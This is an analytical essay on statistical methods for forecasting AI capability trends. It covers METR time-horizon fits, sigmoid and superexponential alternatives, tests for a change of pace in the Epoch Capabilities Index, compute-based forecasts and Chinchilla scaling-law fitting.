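| 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 |

METR's January 2026 table gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. If horizons were following a logistic curve toward a ceiling of 3,200 minutes, or about 53 hours, the underlying exponential would be at 356 minutes instead of 320. The interval is too wide to detect that difference. Its lower end is 47% below the estimate, so the shortfall from the exponential would match the measurement error only when horizons reached nearly half the ceiling, close to the inflection point.

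Several models together provide more information than one, especially because they share part of their error. But an analyst doesn't know the initial exponential in advance, and a fitted exponential has a shallower slope that hides some of the series' shortfall below the initial one. With a doubling time of 131 days, a series at a tenth of its ceiling is only about 14 months from its inflection point and can still look exponential. A good exponential fit is therefore weak evidence against a ceiling only ten times the latest value.

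### The dispute over METR's horizons

Kwa and colleagues fitted their exponential by ordinary least squares on the logarithm of the horizon. They estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They trust the slope more than any single horizon because much of the error is shared across models. The 80% horizon, which requires success on 80% of tasks, is four to six times shorter but doubled at nearly the same pace, every 204 days. Linear and hyperbolic curves fitted poorly. They discuss the logistic in an appendix, arguing that it is essentially impossible to predict when, or whether, a plateau will come without evidence of levelling off.

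Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, drew a different conclusion from METR's data. They used least squares to fit a sigmoid to the raw horizons of the 15 state-of-the-art models up to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, released in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint appeared. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. If the horizons are in minutes, the typical errors are about 5 and 18 minutes.

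These scores are weak evidence of which shape is right. The sigmoid minimises squared error on raw horizons, while METR's curve minimises it on their logarithms, and the comparison scores both on raw horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't fair. A single miss of 71 minutes would also be enough to produce the exponential's total squared error of 15 times 340, so one or two recent models could account for most of it. At the other end of the series, giving GPT-2 a horizon of two minutes instead of two seconds would add less than 1% to the sigmoid's total error.

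Another result in the same comparison shows how much the fitting method matters. Ge and colleagues also fitted a model that multiplies two components:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1+\gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

Here $d$ is the release date, $b$ the ability of the base model and $r$ the contribution of reasoning, which drops out for models without it. When $b$ and $r$ are both exponentials, the combined model's error is 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's plain exponential. But the combined model reduces to a plain exponential when $\gamma_2$ is close to zero, so it could have matched METR's curve almost exactly. It scored worse because its parameters were fitted to the pattern of successes and failures on individual tasks, not to the horizons used for scoring.

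With sigmoids for both components, the error was 204. The base model's inflection fell on 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning on 6 June 2026, then still in the future. This version stays close to METR's projection until about July 2026 and then flattens. The idea behind it is that separate technologies can sustain what looks like a single exponential, each taking over as the last one fades. In a simplified case, Ge and colleagues prove that a product of $k$ equally spaced sigmoids grows like $e^{kx}$ before the first inflection and levels off after the last. In between, its logarithm is roughly

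$$-\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big(k-\frac{x}{\alpha}\Big)^2$$

where $\alpha$ is the spacing between inflections. The slope of this expression is $k - x/\alpha$, which falls steadily to zero. So a fixed set of technologies produces a trend that bends down on a logarithmic chart, and a straight line needs a supply of new ones. Whether AI research will keep finding them is a question that no curve fit can answer, and Ge and colleagues leave it to specialists.

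### What happened to the sigmoid

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes, so a sigmoid that passes near it and has its inflection in June levels off at roughly three to four hours. In the month before the preprint, METR had already published a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on its newer task suite. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. On METR's private tasks alone its horizon was 7 hours, which is still about twice the sigmoid's ceiling.

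Scott Alexander, who wrote the AI 2027 story, emphasises this miss in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He puts the paper first in a mock hall of fame of plateaus that forecasters predicted too early. The other entries are United Nations projections that falling birth rates would soon stabilise, and repeated forecasts that yearly additions of solar power would level off. He accepts that every exponential ends, but denies that exponentials tend to end just when someone analyses them.

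He chose examples that all support the same conclusion, but the essay also includes a case where growth did stop. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine and then stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h. Ge and colleagues did not present their sigmoid as a forecast. They wrote that they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, and called continued exponential growth plausible. But they also state in their abstract that the data do not support exponential growth even over shorter horizons, which is a much stronger claim than fragility and invited the test that followed.

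The exponential forecast was also too low. Starting from o3 and doubling every 207 days gives a little under five hours for February 2026, less than half of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon. The fitted line would give an even lower value, because o3 was already above it. A shorter doubling time corrects this without changing the shape of the curve, whereas the sigmoid needs a new ceiling. The later horizons therefore rule out one particular plateau, but they don't show that the growth is exponential.

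For anyone who knows nothing about the cause of a trend, Alexander proposes Lindy's law as a default: expect it to last about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted $a$ years has a probability of

$$\frac{x}{a+x}$$

of ending within the next $x$ years. He counts seven years of AI scaling, which gives a 22% chance of an end within two years. The answer depends heavily on the count, though. If the faster pace since 2024 is a separate trend that has lasted two years, its chance of ending within another two is 50%. Alexander himself prefers to understand the process behind a trend where possible, and uses the rule only for cases where nobody does.

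### A trend that reaches infinity

Forecasters have also used the same data to project curves that rise faster than an exponential. Besides using the RE-Bench method, Lifland and Jurkovic extrapolated METR's 80% horizon to estimate when a company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that does any coding task as well as the company's best engineer and much faster and more cheaply. They started from a horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave 45% probability to a constant doubling time, 45% to one that shrinks by 10% with every doubling and 10% to one that grows by 10%. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.

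If $T_0$ is the initial doubling time and $\alpha$ the shrinkage, the first $n$ doublings take

$$t = T_0\big(1+(1-\alpha)+\dots+(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big) = \frac{T_0}{\alpha}\big(1-(1-\alpha)^n\big)$$

Solving for $n$ and putting it into $H = H_0 2^n$ gives the horizon at time $t$:

$$H(t) = H_0\Big(1-\frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\Big)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

When $\alpha = 0.1$, the exponent is −6.58 and the horizon becomes infinite at $t = T_0/\alpha$, which is 45 months. The ordinary hyperbola is the same formula with $\alpha = 0.5$, where each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The poor hyperbolic fit that Kwa and colleagues found therefore doesn't rule out the much gentler acceleration in AI 2027.

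In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal derived this formula from the forecast's verbal description. His main objection is that the date when the curve reaches infinity depends on neither the starting horizon nor the threshold. Even with a starting horizon of a nanosecond and a threshold of a trillion years, the curve would reach the threshold before the end of 2029. The next table compares the thresholds that Jurkovic and Lifland chose, leaving out the other adjustments in their model, such as AI speeding up research.

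| Threshold for a superhuman coder | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

The two forecasters disagree by a factor of 80 about the horizon a superhuman coder needs. With a constant doubling time, that disagreement moves the arrival date by 28 months, but with a shrinking one it moves the date by only eight. When the doubling time shrinks, the date therefore depends mostly on $T_0$ and $\alpha$. The horizon would become infinite at 90 months with 5% shrinkage and at under 23 months with 20%, yet the original simulation fixed $\alpha$ at exactly 10%. Lifland's May 2025 update added uncertainty to $\alpha$.

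According to titotal, a reader of the forecast ran the simulation from a starting point of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. This moved the median arrival date only from 2027 to 2035, though lowering the starting point by nearly 36 doublings should have delayed it far more.

Lifland and Jurkovic gave two main reasons for expecting acceleration. METR's doubling time was shorter from 2024 onwards than over the whole period since 2019, and going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step for people than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Titotal replies that a recent speed-up could equally be a move to a faster exponential or a temporary burst. On the second point, he suspects that long tasks are relatively harder for language models because they have far fewer worked examples of long tasks to learn from than of short ones.

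The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, makes a more general argument. If AI will one day outperform people at tasks of every length, its horizon will be infinite, so the trend has to reach infinity at some finite date. Kwa and colleagues make a similar argument about artificial general intelligence in their appendix. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show how the horizon would get there. The horizon could double at a constant rate for years and then jump. It could also become infinite without any explosion in ability, because a 50% horizon is infinite once the success rate on ever longer tasks levels off above 50%.

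Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests how that could happen. An AI that notices and repairs its own mistakes can keep going, so beyond some point each doubling is easier than the last. According to the post, software tasks with easily checked results have already reached that stage. Tasks that need good judgement may not follow the same pattern, because the AI often fails to recognise its mistakes on them.

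In a comment below his essay, titotal criticized the late part of the curve. At the central settings, the horizon goes from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks. Compute, data and staff hardly change in that time, and the speed-up from AI doing research is modelled separately, so he saw nothing that would cause the jump. A reply, apparently from one of the AI 2027 authors, said that a faster exponential would have worked nearly as well. That is roughly true for any one threshold, but the doubling time required to match the accelerating curve's date is 2.9 months for Jurkovic's threshold and 2.3 months for Lifland's.

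The AI 2027 forecasters conceded that their choice of function was fairly arbitrary. They kept acceleration, which they find most convincing at very long horizons, and estimated that without it their other assumptions still gave more than a 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. They also defended modelling effects that have no data yet, because leaving out an important effect is also a choice. An outside commentary, *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, agrees with them on this and argues that the critic titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

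Later versions depend less on the disputed curve. Lifland's median from the time-horizon method had moved from 2027 to 2029 in the May 2025 update. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* announced a restructured model that incorporated some of the criticisms. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds a way to anchor the forecast on how much AI speeds up coding instead of on time horizons. The required level is much less uncertain on that measure, so faster-than-exponential growth matters less. The update also estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027. That supports a fast trend, but it can't show that growth is faster than exponential, because a steeper exponential would have looked similar so far.

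### Whether any scale has equal intervals

Anyone who argues from a curve that progress is accelerating assumes that equal distances on the vertical axis represent equal amounts of progress. No known scale for AI capability guarantees this. Replacing $y$ with $\log y$, or with any other increasing function of $y$, leaves the ranking of models unchanged but can make a curve that bends upwards straight or bend it downwards.

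The choice of scale changes the shape of the trend in METR's data. Across the models METR tested, the time horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6% or so of tasks completed. Progress is therefore exponential when measured in minutes, but close to a straight line, with a steeper stretch since 2024, when measured by the share of tasks completed. METR's corrected horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are 293 and 719 minutes. If each extra minute represented the same gain in ability, AI would have progressed more in the few months between these two models than in its whole history up to Opus 4.5, which few people would accept.

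The exponential trend may reflect how human completion times scale more than how AI improves. The time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as tasks get harder, and differences in skill tend to multiply completion times rather than add to them. A steady rise in the difficulty of tasks that models can handle would then appear as exponential growth when measured in human minutes.

The ECI has the same problem. The distances between its scores depend on giving every benchmark's S-curve the same logistic form. Other S-shaped functions can fit benchmark scores about equally well and would space the models differently. If each benchmark could have its own shape, the data would determine only the order of the models. The ECI and METR's time horizons could also share a distortion. Both series steepened around 2024, when new benchmarks concentrated on reasoning and frontier models moved from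 METR's very short tasks to its longer ones. If those benchmarks and longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would look like a speed-up on both scales.

An employer who wants to know when AI can do a week's work cares about the length of tasks, so minutes are the right unit whether or not they measure ability evenly. Changing the scale of the same curve doesn't change its forecast, since a straight line through log horizons crosses 167 hours on the same date as the matching exponential. The scale matters when forecasters prefer simple curves, because which curves are simple depends on the scale. A straight line in minutes, a straight line in doublings and a straight line in the share of tasks completed give three different forecasts. Doublings are a sensible default for horizons because the past trend is nearly straight on that scale and the measurement errors are of similar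 size along it, but a bend in the line doesn't by itself show that ability has started to grow faster or slower. Comparing how well the shapes forecast requires later data, which Epoch AI used to test eight curves.

### Compute instead of the date

The horizontal axis is a choice too. Calendar time doesn't cause progress, and a trend over time continues only if its causes do. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, replaced the date with computing power. In their model the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. Once the model settles into steady growth, the horizon's growth rate is

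$$g_{\text{horizon}} = \gamma\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\Big)\,g_{\text{compute}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the percentage gain in horizon from 1% more training compute with fixed algorithms, and $\lambda/\beta$ is the growth in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% of growth in experimental compute. If compute grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast. A milestone five doublings away, at seven months per doubling, would then take 70 months to reach instead of 35.

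Whitfill and colleagues then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the remaining doublings happen after growth slows.

To check the theory, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, where the algorithms stay nearly the same while compute varies by about four orders of magnitude. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope relating log horizon to log compute explained 91% of the remaining variation, and 95% after they corrected for models trained with an inefficient balance of size and data. The points levelled off somewhat at the top, and they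 don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

This comparison tests only $\gamma$. The effect of compute on algorithms comes from theory, and the historical series can't confirm it. Compute and horizons both rose along straight lines on a logarithmic scale between 2019 and 2025, so compute would fit horizons well even if it had no effect on them. The date would fit just as well, and using it in place of compute on the horizontal axis gives the same forecast until compute leaves its trend.

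The model also assumes that compute limits research, which rules out a rapid acceleration in which AI systems improve algorithms without more hardware. With human researchers added to the model, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, but AI systems doing the research could change the result far more.

The faster pace since 2024 also makes compute harder to use as the horizontal axis. METR's doubling times for recent models are well below seven months, so the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth has stayed constant only if compute growth sped up to match. Outsiders can't easily check this because most closed models of 2026 have no public compute estimate. The compute axis is most useful for conditional forecasts, such as what happens to horizons if spending slows in 2028. For the next year or so, when much of the hardware is already on order, using compute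 adds an uncertain conversion and is unlikely to give a better forecast than using the date.

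## Choosing the start date and testing for a change of pace

If a series has changed pace, a fit's start date can matter as much as the shape of the curve. In METR's January 2026 figures, moving the start date from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by more than half.

### One forecast from three start dates

Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, and METR's January table lists its horizon as 320 minutes. Seventy-three days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. If the doubling time is $T$ days, the forecast for that date is $320 \times 2^{73/T}$ minutes. The last column extends the same three trends until the horizon reaches one working month, or 167 hours.

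| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Forecast after 73 days | 167 hours reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 6.9 hours | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 7.9 hours | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 9.4 hours | February 2027 |

METR estimates Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, above all three forecasts and closest to the fastest. This is weak evidence for starting the fit in 2024. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for the model runs from 5 to 66 hours, so it contains all three forecasts. On METR's private tasks alone, the model's horizon is 7 hours 11 minutes, between the two slower forecasts. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day, and its horizon of about 5.8 hours is below all three forecasts. Choosing Claude Opus 4.6 as the test case because it set a record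 biases the test towards the fastest rate.

The comparison also mixes two versions of the data. The 320 minutes and the three doubling times predate METR's March 2026 correction, while the 12 hours is a corrected value. The corrected horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 293 minutes, which lowers the forecasts to 6.3, 7.2 and 8.6 hours. Using corrected values for both models gives 1.3 doublings in 73 days. METR's original values, 320 minutes and about 14.5 hours, give 1.4, and the mixed pair gives 1.2. An exact comparison would also need doubling times re-estimated from the corrected data.

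Later data have hardly changed the two longer fits. Poleg's dashboard, which includes observations up to April 2026, lists METR's fitted doubling times as about 188 days for all models and 129 days for models since 2023.

### The cost of a short window

A long window averages old and new rates of progress. Suppose the pace changed once, without a jump in level, and the new pace covers the last fraction $m$ of the window. A straight line through evenly spaced points then has a slope that gives the new pace a weight of

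$$w = 3m^2 - 2m^3$$

If the new pace covers the last quarter of the window, its weight in the fitted slope is 16%. At half the window it is 50%, and at three quarters it is 84%. A fit that starts in 2019 would therefore be slow to reflect a change in 2024, although recent years have more models and so get more weight than these percentages imply.

A short window avoids old data but makes the slope much noisier. With evenly spaced points and independent errors, the slope's standard error is roughly proportional to $n^{-3/2}$, where $n$ is the number of points. Keeping only the last quarter of the points makes the standard error about eight times as large.

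METR's published intervals don't include uncertainty from the choice of start date, because METR calculates them by resampling tasks and repeated runs while keeping the start date fixed. The 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, but starting one year later gives 88.6 days.

It is safest to choose a start date for a reason that doesn't depend on the slope, such as the first release of a new kind of model. An analyst can also plot the doubling time for every possible start date. If it stays about the same over a range of dates, the choice within that range hardly matters. METR's three values have no such stable range.

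Training compute is an earlier example of a fast trend that did not last. *AI and Compute* (OpenAI, 2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) used a larger sample and found a doubling time of about six months since 2010, and about ten months for a separate group of very large models since late 2015. Epoch AI later estimated that frontier training compute grows four to five times a year, or doubles every five to six months.

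Individual models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3, from May 2020, used $3.1\times10^{23}$ FLOP of training compute and that GPT-4, from March 2023, used roughly $2.1\times10^{25}$. This is a 68-fold increase, or a doubling every 5.5 months. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, GPT-4 would have used about 14 times its estimated amount. The gap between OpenAI's figure and the later ones probably reflects both a different choice of systems and a real slowdown, since few budgets can grow elevenfold every year.

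### Fitting a line with a bend

Instead of discarding old data, an analyst can let the slope change once:

$$y_i = a + b\,t_i + c\,\max(0,\,t_i-\tau) + e_i$$

The slope is $b$ before the date $\tau$ and $b+c$ after it, and the two lines meet at $\tau$. The analyst fits both lines together by ordinary least squares for each of many candidate dates and keeps the date with the smallest sum of squared errors.

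Epoch AI applied this method to the ECI, using data up to December 2025. It extended the index back to December 2021, giving 149 models, of which 17 set a record. It tried 5,000 dates, leaving out the first and last tenth of the range. The best date was 8 April 2024, with slopes of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after, an 85% increase. Epoch AI rounds this to 90% in its summary.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because setting $c$ to zero makes it straight. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) therefore adds a penalty for each parameter:

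$$\text{BIC} = n\ln\frac{\text{RSS}}{n} + k\ln n$$

RSS is the sum of squared errors, $k$ is the number of parameters, and the model with the lower BIC is preferred. With 17 points, each parameter adds 2.83 to the BIC. The bend adds two parameters, $c$ and $\tau$, so it lowers the BIC only if it reduces the RSS by at least 28%.

Adding a bend to the ECI trend reduces the fit's error by about 42% and lowers the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch AI converts the difference in BIC into a Bayes factor of 5.7, the number by which the data should multiply the odds of a bend. Someone who began with even odds would then put the probability of a bend at 85%, and someone who began at four to one against would put it at only 59%.

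Those figures were calculated by counting the break date as one ordinary parameter, but searching thousands of dates gives an analyst more freedom to fit noise than one ordinary parameter does. The bent line still does slightly better if the date is counted as two parameters, but it does worse if the date is counted as three.

### Allowing for the search

An ordinary significance test has the same weakness. It gives the probability that chance alone would produce a bend this large at a date chosen in advance. For Epoch AI's 17 records, the $F$ statistic is about 10 and that probability is 0.7%. But Epoch AI chose the date where a bend most improves the fit, so the bend should be compared with the largest one that a search would find in data without a break.

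When the true trend is straight, searching its middle 80% for a bend turns up one that passes the ordinary 5% test about one time in five. This figure assumes evenly spaced points and independent, normally distributed errors.

The econometrician Donald Andrews published a test in 1993 that accounts for searching over break dates. The analyst computes $F$ for every permitted break date, takes the largest value, and compares it with the distribution of that maximum when there is no break. If one coefficient may change and the search covers the middle 70% of a large sample, the 5% threshold is about 8.7, compared with 3.8 for a date fixed in advance.

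Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron later extended the approach to several breaks at unknown dates. Their method finds the best-fitting set of dates for each number of breaks, then tests whether adding one more break improves the fit by more than a search over dates would by chance. It also gives confidence intervals for the break dates.

The bend in the ECI narrowly passes Andrews's 5% threshold, but that threshold is for large samples and isn't exact for two lines that must meet. The ordinary test gives a 0.7% probability of a chance result, while a calculation for connected lines through 17 evenly spaced points gives about 4%. This is still evidence of a bend, but much weaker than the ordinary test indicates.

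Neither remedy works well on 15 to 30 points. Analysts often require each segment in Bai and Perron's method to contain at least 15% of the data. For 17 points, that minimum is three, which is too few to estimate a slope and its error reliably. Longer segments leave room for only one or two breaks. A real change in pace can also go undetected because so few points follow it.

Simulation suits short series better. The analyst generates thousands of series that follow a straight trend, using the actual release dates and realistic errors, runs the full search on each, and counts how often the largest $F$ exceeds the observed one.

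Epoch AI instead resampled the observed data 2,000 times, and the bent line had the lower BIC in about 80% of the samples. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one or two models, but it doesn't measure how often false alarms occur, because any accidental bend in the original data carries over into the resampled data.

The resampling also gives a 90% interval of 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 for the break date, and of 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up. The earlier pace was uneven. The record rose by 14.6 points in the 14 weeks up to GPT-3.5, 7.2 in the following year up to GPT-4, and 0.8 in the 50 weeks after that. Epoch AI warns that its pre-2023 scores are imprecise, but reports that excluding them doesn't substantially change its conclusions.

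The assumption of independent errors is a larger problem. If the ECI is a random walk with drift, only the first and last observations in each stretch help to estimate the drift. The estimate is then 9.9 points a year up to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 and 16.6 afterwards. The difference of 6.7 has a standard error of roughly 7 to 8, so chance could easily explain it. The 17 observations are therefore fairly good evidence of a bend if departures from the trend fade quickly, but almost no evidence if they last.

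### Smoothing before the test

Smoothing a series before testing for a break makes the break harder to date. A centred five-point average turns a sudden change in slope into a gradual one that takes five steps and begins two steps too early. A trailing five-point average also spreads the change over five steps, but the change starts on time and ends late.

Smoothing a series with a five-point moving average before testing it also makes false alarms much more common. Averaging five independent errors divides their variance by five and gives neighbouring averages a correlation of 0.8. In a long series, the estimated change in slope stays nearly the same while the residuals around the line shrink, so the ordinary test overstates $F$ about fivefold. Even when the break date is fixed in advance, a nominal 5% test finds a break in about 38% of series that have none.

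Daily interpolation has an even larger effect on BIC. Epoch AI's 17 records would become 1,442 daily values, which the formula would treat as independent observations. To lower BIC, a bend would then have to reduce the sum of squared errors by only 1%, rather than 28%. Epoch AI avoided both problems in this analysis by fitting the unsmoothed records.

If the errors depend on each other, an analyst can use standard errors that allow for this or simulate errors with the same dependence. Both methods require an estimate of how long shocks last, and a short series can't provide a precise one. It is therefore better to report the result both for independent errors and for a random walk.

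### The change of pace in 2024

Several analysts have found a similar bend in METR's horizons, but they disagree about its date. Epoch AI estimates that growth sped up by 40% in October 2024. An independent analyst, in a fit posted online, dates the break to March 2024 for the 50% horizon and April 2024 for the 80% horizon. The analyst also fitted a straight line and a quadratic to the logarithms of the horizons. The bent line did best on the Akaike information criterion, which resembles BIC but has a penalty of two per parameter.

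In another online analysis, the analyst randomly removed a fifth of the models several thousand times. Half of the resulting break dates fell between February and May 2024, but the 5th percentile was in January 2023. The faster recent pace is much more consistent across these fits than the date it began.

Forcing the two lines to meet may explain why the break falls in spring 2024, which seems too early for reasoning models to be the cause. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, that September. Epoch AI has also fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, with slopes of 14 and 6 points a year. On 12 September 2024, the line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the other at 132.6, so the new models brought a jump of 4.7 points as well as a steeper slope.

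The two lines cross in early February 2024 when extended backwards. A fit that allows a bend but no jump has to start rising early to reach the level of the later models. A fitted break in spring 2024 is therefore compatible with a change in September.

Fitting a separate line to each group of models avoids a search for the date, but hindsight can still affect the choice of groups. Epoch AI chose its grouping after it had seen faster progress, and it counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves and found acceleration on three of four measures.

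The ECI and METR's time horizons share some data, and the tasks that became important in 2024 could have changed the slope of both series even if ability rose steadily. Their agreement is therefore not independent confirmation of a change of pace.

METR's change of task suite shows that such an effect is possible. Moving to the newer suite shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89 days but left the figure since 2019 at 196 days. The new tasks lowered the horizons of the GPT-4 versions and raised those of recent models (GPT-5's by 55%), which made the bend sharper even though the models hadn't changed. However, the trend already bent on the old suite.

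Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length rises from two to 30 minutes. This suggests a more specific artefact, because horizons should then have grown unusually fast while the best models were in that range.

The timing doesn't fit this explanation. On METR's older suite, horizons rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 29.6 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, doubling every 239 days. They then doubled every 121 days, reaching 289 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5. Growth was faster after models had left the easy range, so correcting for this effect would make the acceleration look larger. Fithian's result doesn't rule out other shared artefacts, such as tests that favour the skills developers were training at the time.

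### Detecting another change

Both series may change pace again. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how soon their method, on which the ECI is based, could detect a sudden acceleration. They could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Their simulations contained a single, abrupt break, and they note that a real acceleration might be more gradual and need other methods.

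A single new record would take longer to reveal the change. Suppose the ECI's pace had doubled from 14 to 28 points a year in June 2026. After three months, the frontier would have been 3.5 points above the old line, well within Epoch AI's 90% range for a new record. It would have left that range after just over five months. Several records can reveal a change sooner, provided their errors are not all in the same direction.

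The latest data don't show another clear break in the trend. As of 1 September 2026, the ECI's records since September 2024 still followed a straight line. The doubling time of about 110 days reported for METR's horizons in November isn't enough to tell whether the pace changed again, because the tasks changed too.

For forecasts made now, September 2024 is a reasonable start date because a new kind of model arrived then. A fit that starts there uses only two years of data and assumes that the faster pace will last. A second fit from 2023 shows how much the forecast depends on that assumption. METR's January figures imply that starting in 2023 instead of 2024 delays the forecast date for a working-month horizon by about seven months.

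## Fitting scaling laws that relate loss to compute and data

A scaling law contains no dates, so an analyst who fits one doesn't have to choose a start year. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the formula that much later work builds on:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts), and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The loss $L$ is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

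The floor $E$ is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text can't be predicted perfectly. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, which would remain even if training were perfect. The term $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The exponents set how fast these two terms shrink. With $\alpha$ at 0.35, doubling the number of parameters cuts the size term by about a fifth.

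Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the best current estimates of the five constants, its predicted loss is 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, or about 1.97. That corresponds to a typical probability of 14% for the correct next token, compared with 16% for an ideal predictor. More training can remove only the last two terms, which make up 8% of the loss.

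Training takes roughly $C = 6ND$ FLOP, so a fixed budget forces a choice between a larger model and more data. Minimising the loss at a fixed $C$ gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad N_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{a}, \quad D_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{b}, \qquad a = \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}, \quad b = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

If the data term shrinks more slowly than the size term, the optimal number of tokens grows faster with compute than the optimal model size. When developers follow this split, the reducible part of the loss falls in proportion to $C^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma = \alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. A forecaster can combine $\gamma$ with the doubling time of compute to estimate when the loss will reach a given level.

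### Three ways to fit the law

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split in three ways. One uses the lower envelope of the training curves:

1. For each model size up to 10 billion parameters, train four runs of different lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest. In each run, lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by a factor of ten.
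2. Smooth each run's loss curve and interpolate it, so that every amount of compute along the run has a loss.
3. At 1,500 amounts of compute, evenly spaced on a log scale, find the run with the lowest loss. Record its model size and the tokens it had seen by then.
4. Fit power laws to the recorded sizes and token counts to get $a$ and $b$.

The parabola method starts from nine fixed compute budgets between $6\times10^{18}$ and $3\times10^{21}$ FLOP. At each budget, the researchers trained models of many sizes and gave each one just enough tokens to use up the budget. Small models have higher loss because they have too few parameters, and large ones because they are trained on too little data, so a plot of final loss against $\log N$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, is U-shaped. The researchers fitted a parabola to each curve, took its lowest point as the best size for that budget,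 and fitted a line to the nine best sizes against budget on log scales.

The direct fit estimates all five constants at once from the final losses. It minimises

$$\sum_i H_{\delta}(r_i), \qquad r_i = \ln\frac{\text{predicted loss of run } i}{\text{measured loss of run } i}$$

The Huber penalty $H_{\delta}$ grows with the square of a small error but only in proportion to a large one, so a few bad runs can't dominate the fit. The threshold between the two, $\delta$, was 0.001, or an error of about 0.1%. The minimum can't be solved for exactly, so an optimiser searched from 4,500 starting points and kept the best result.

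| Method | Estimate of $a$ | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lower envelope | 0.50 | 0.488 to 0.502 |
| Parabolas | 0.49 | 0.462 to 0.534 |
| Direct fit | 0.46 | 0.454 to 0.455 |

All three results imply that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded in 2020 that a tenfold increase in compute should go mostly into model size, with 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their answer by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size but scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and did better on nearly every other test.

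The comparison supports training smaller models on more data, but two large runs can't determine the exponents. Estimates of the best model size for Gopher's compute budget ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters, and the researchers tested only a model at the upper end.

### Smoothing the training curves

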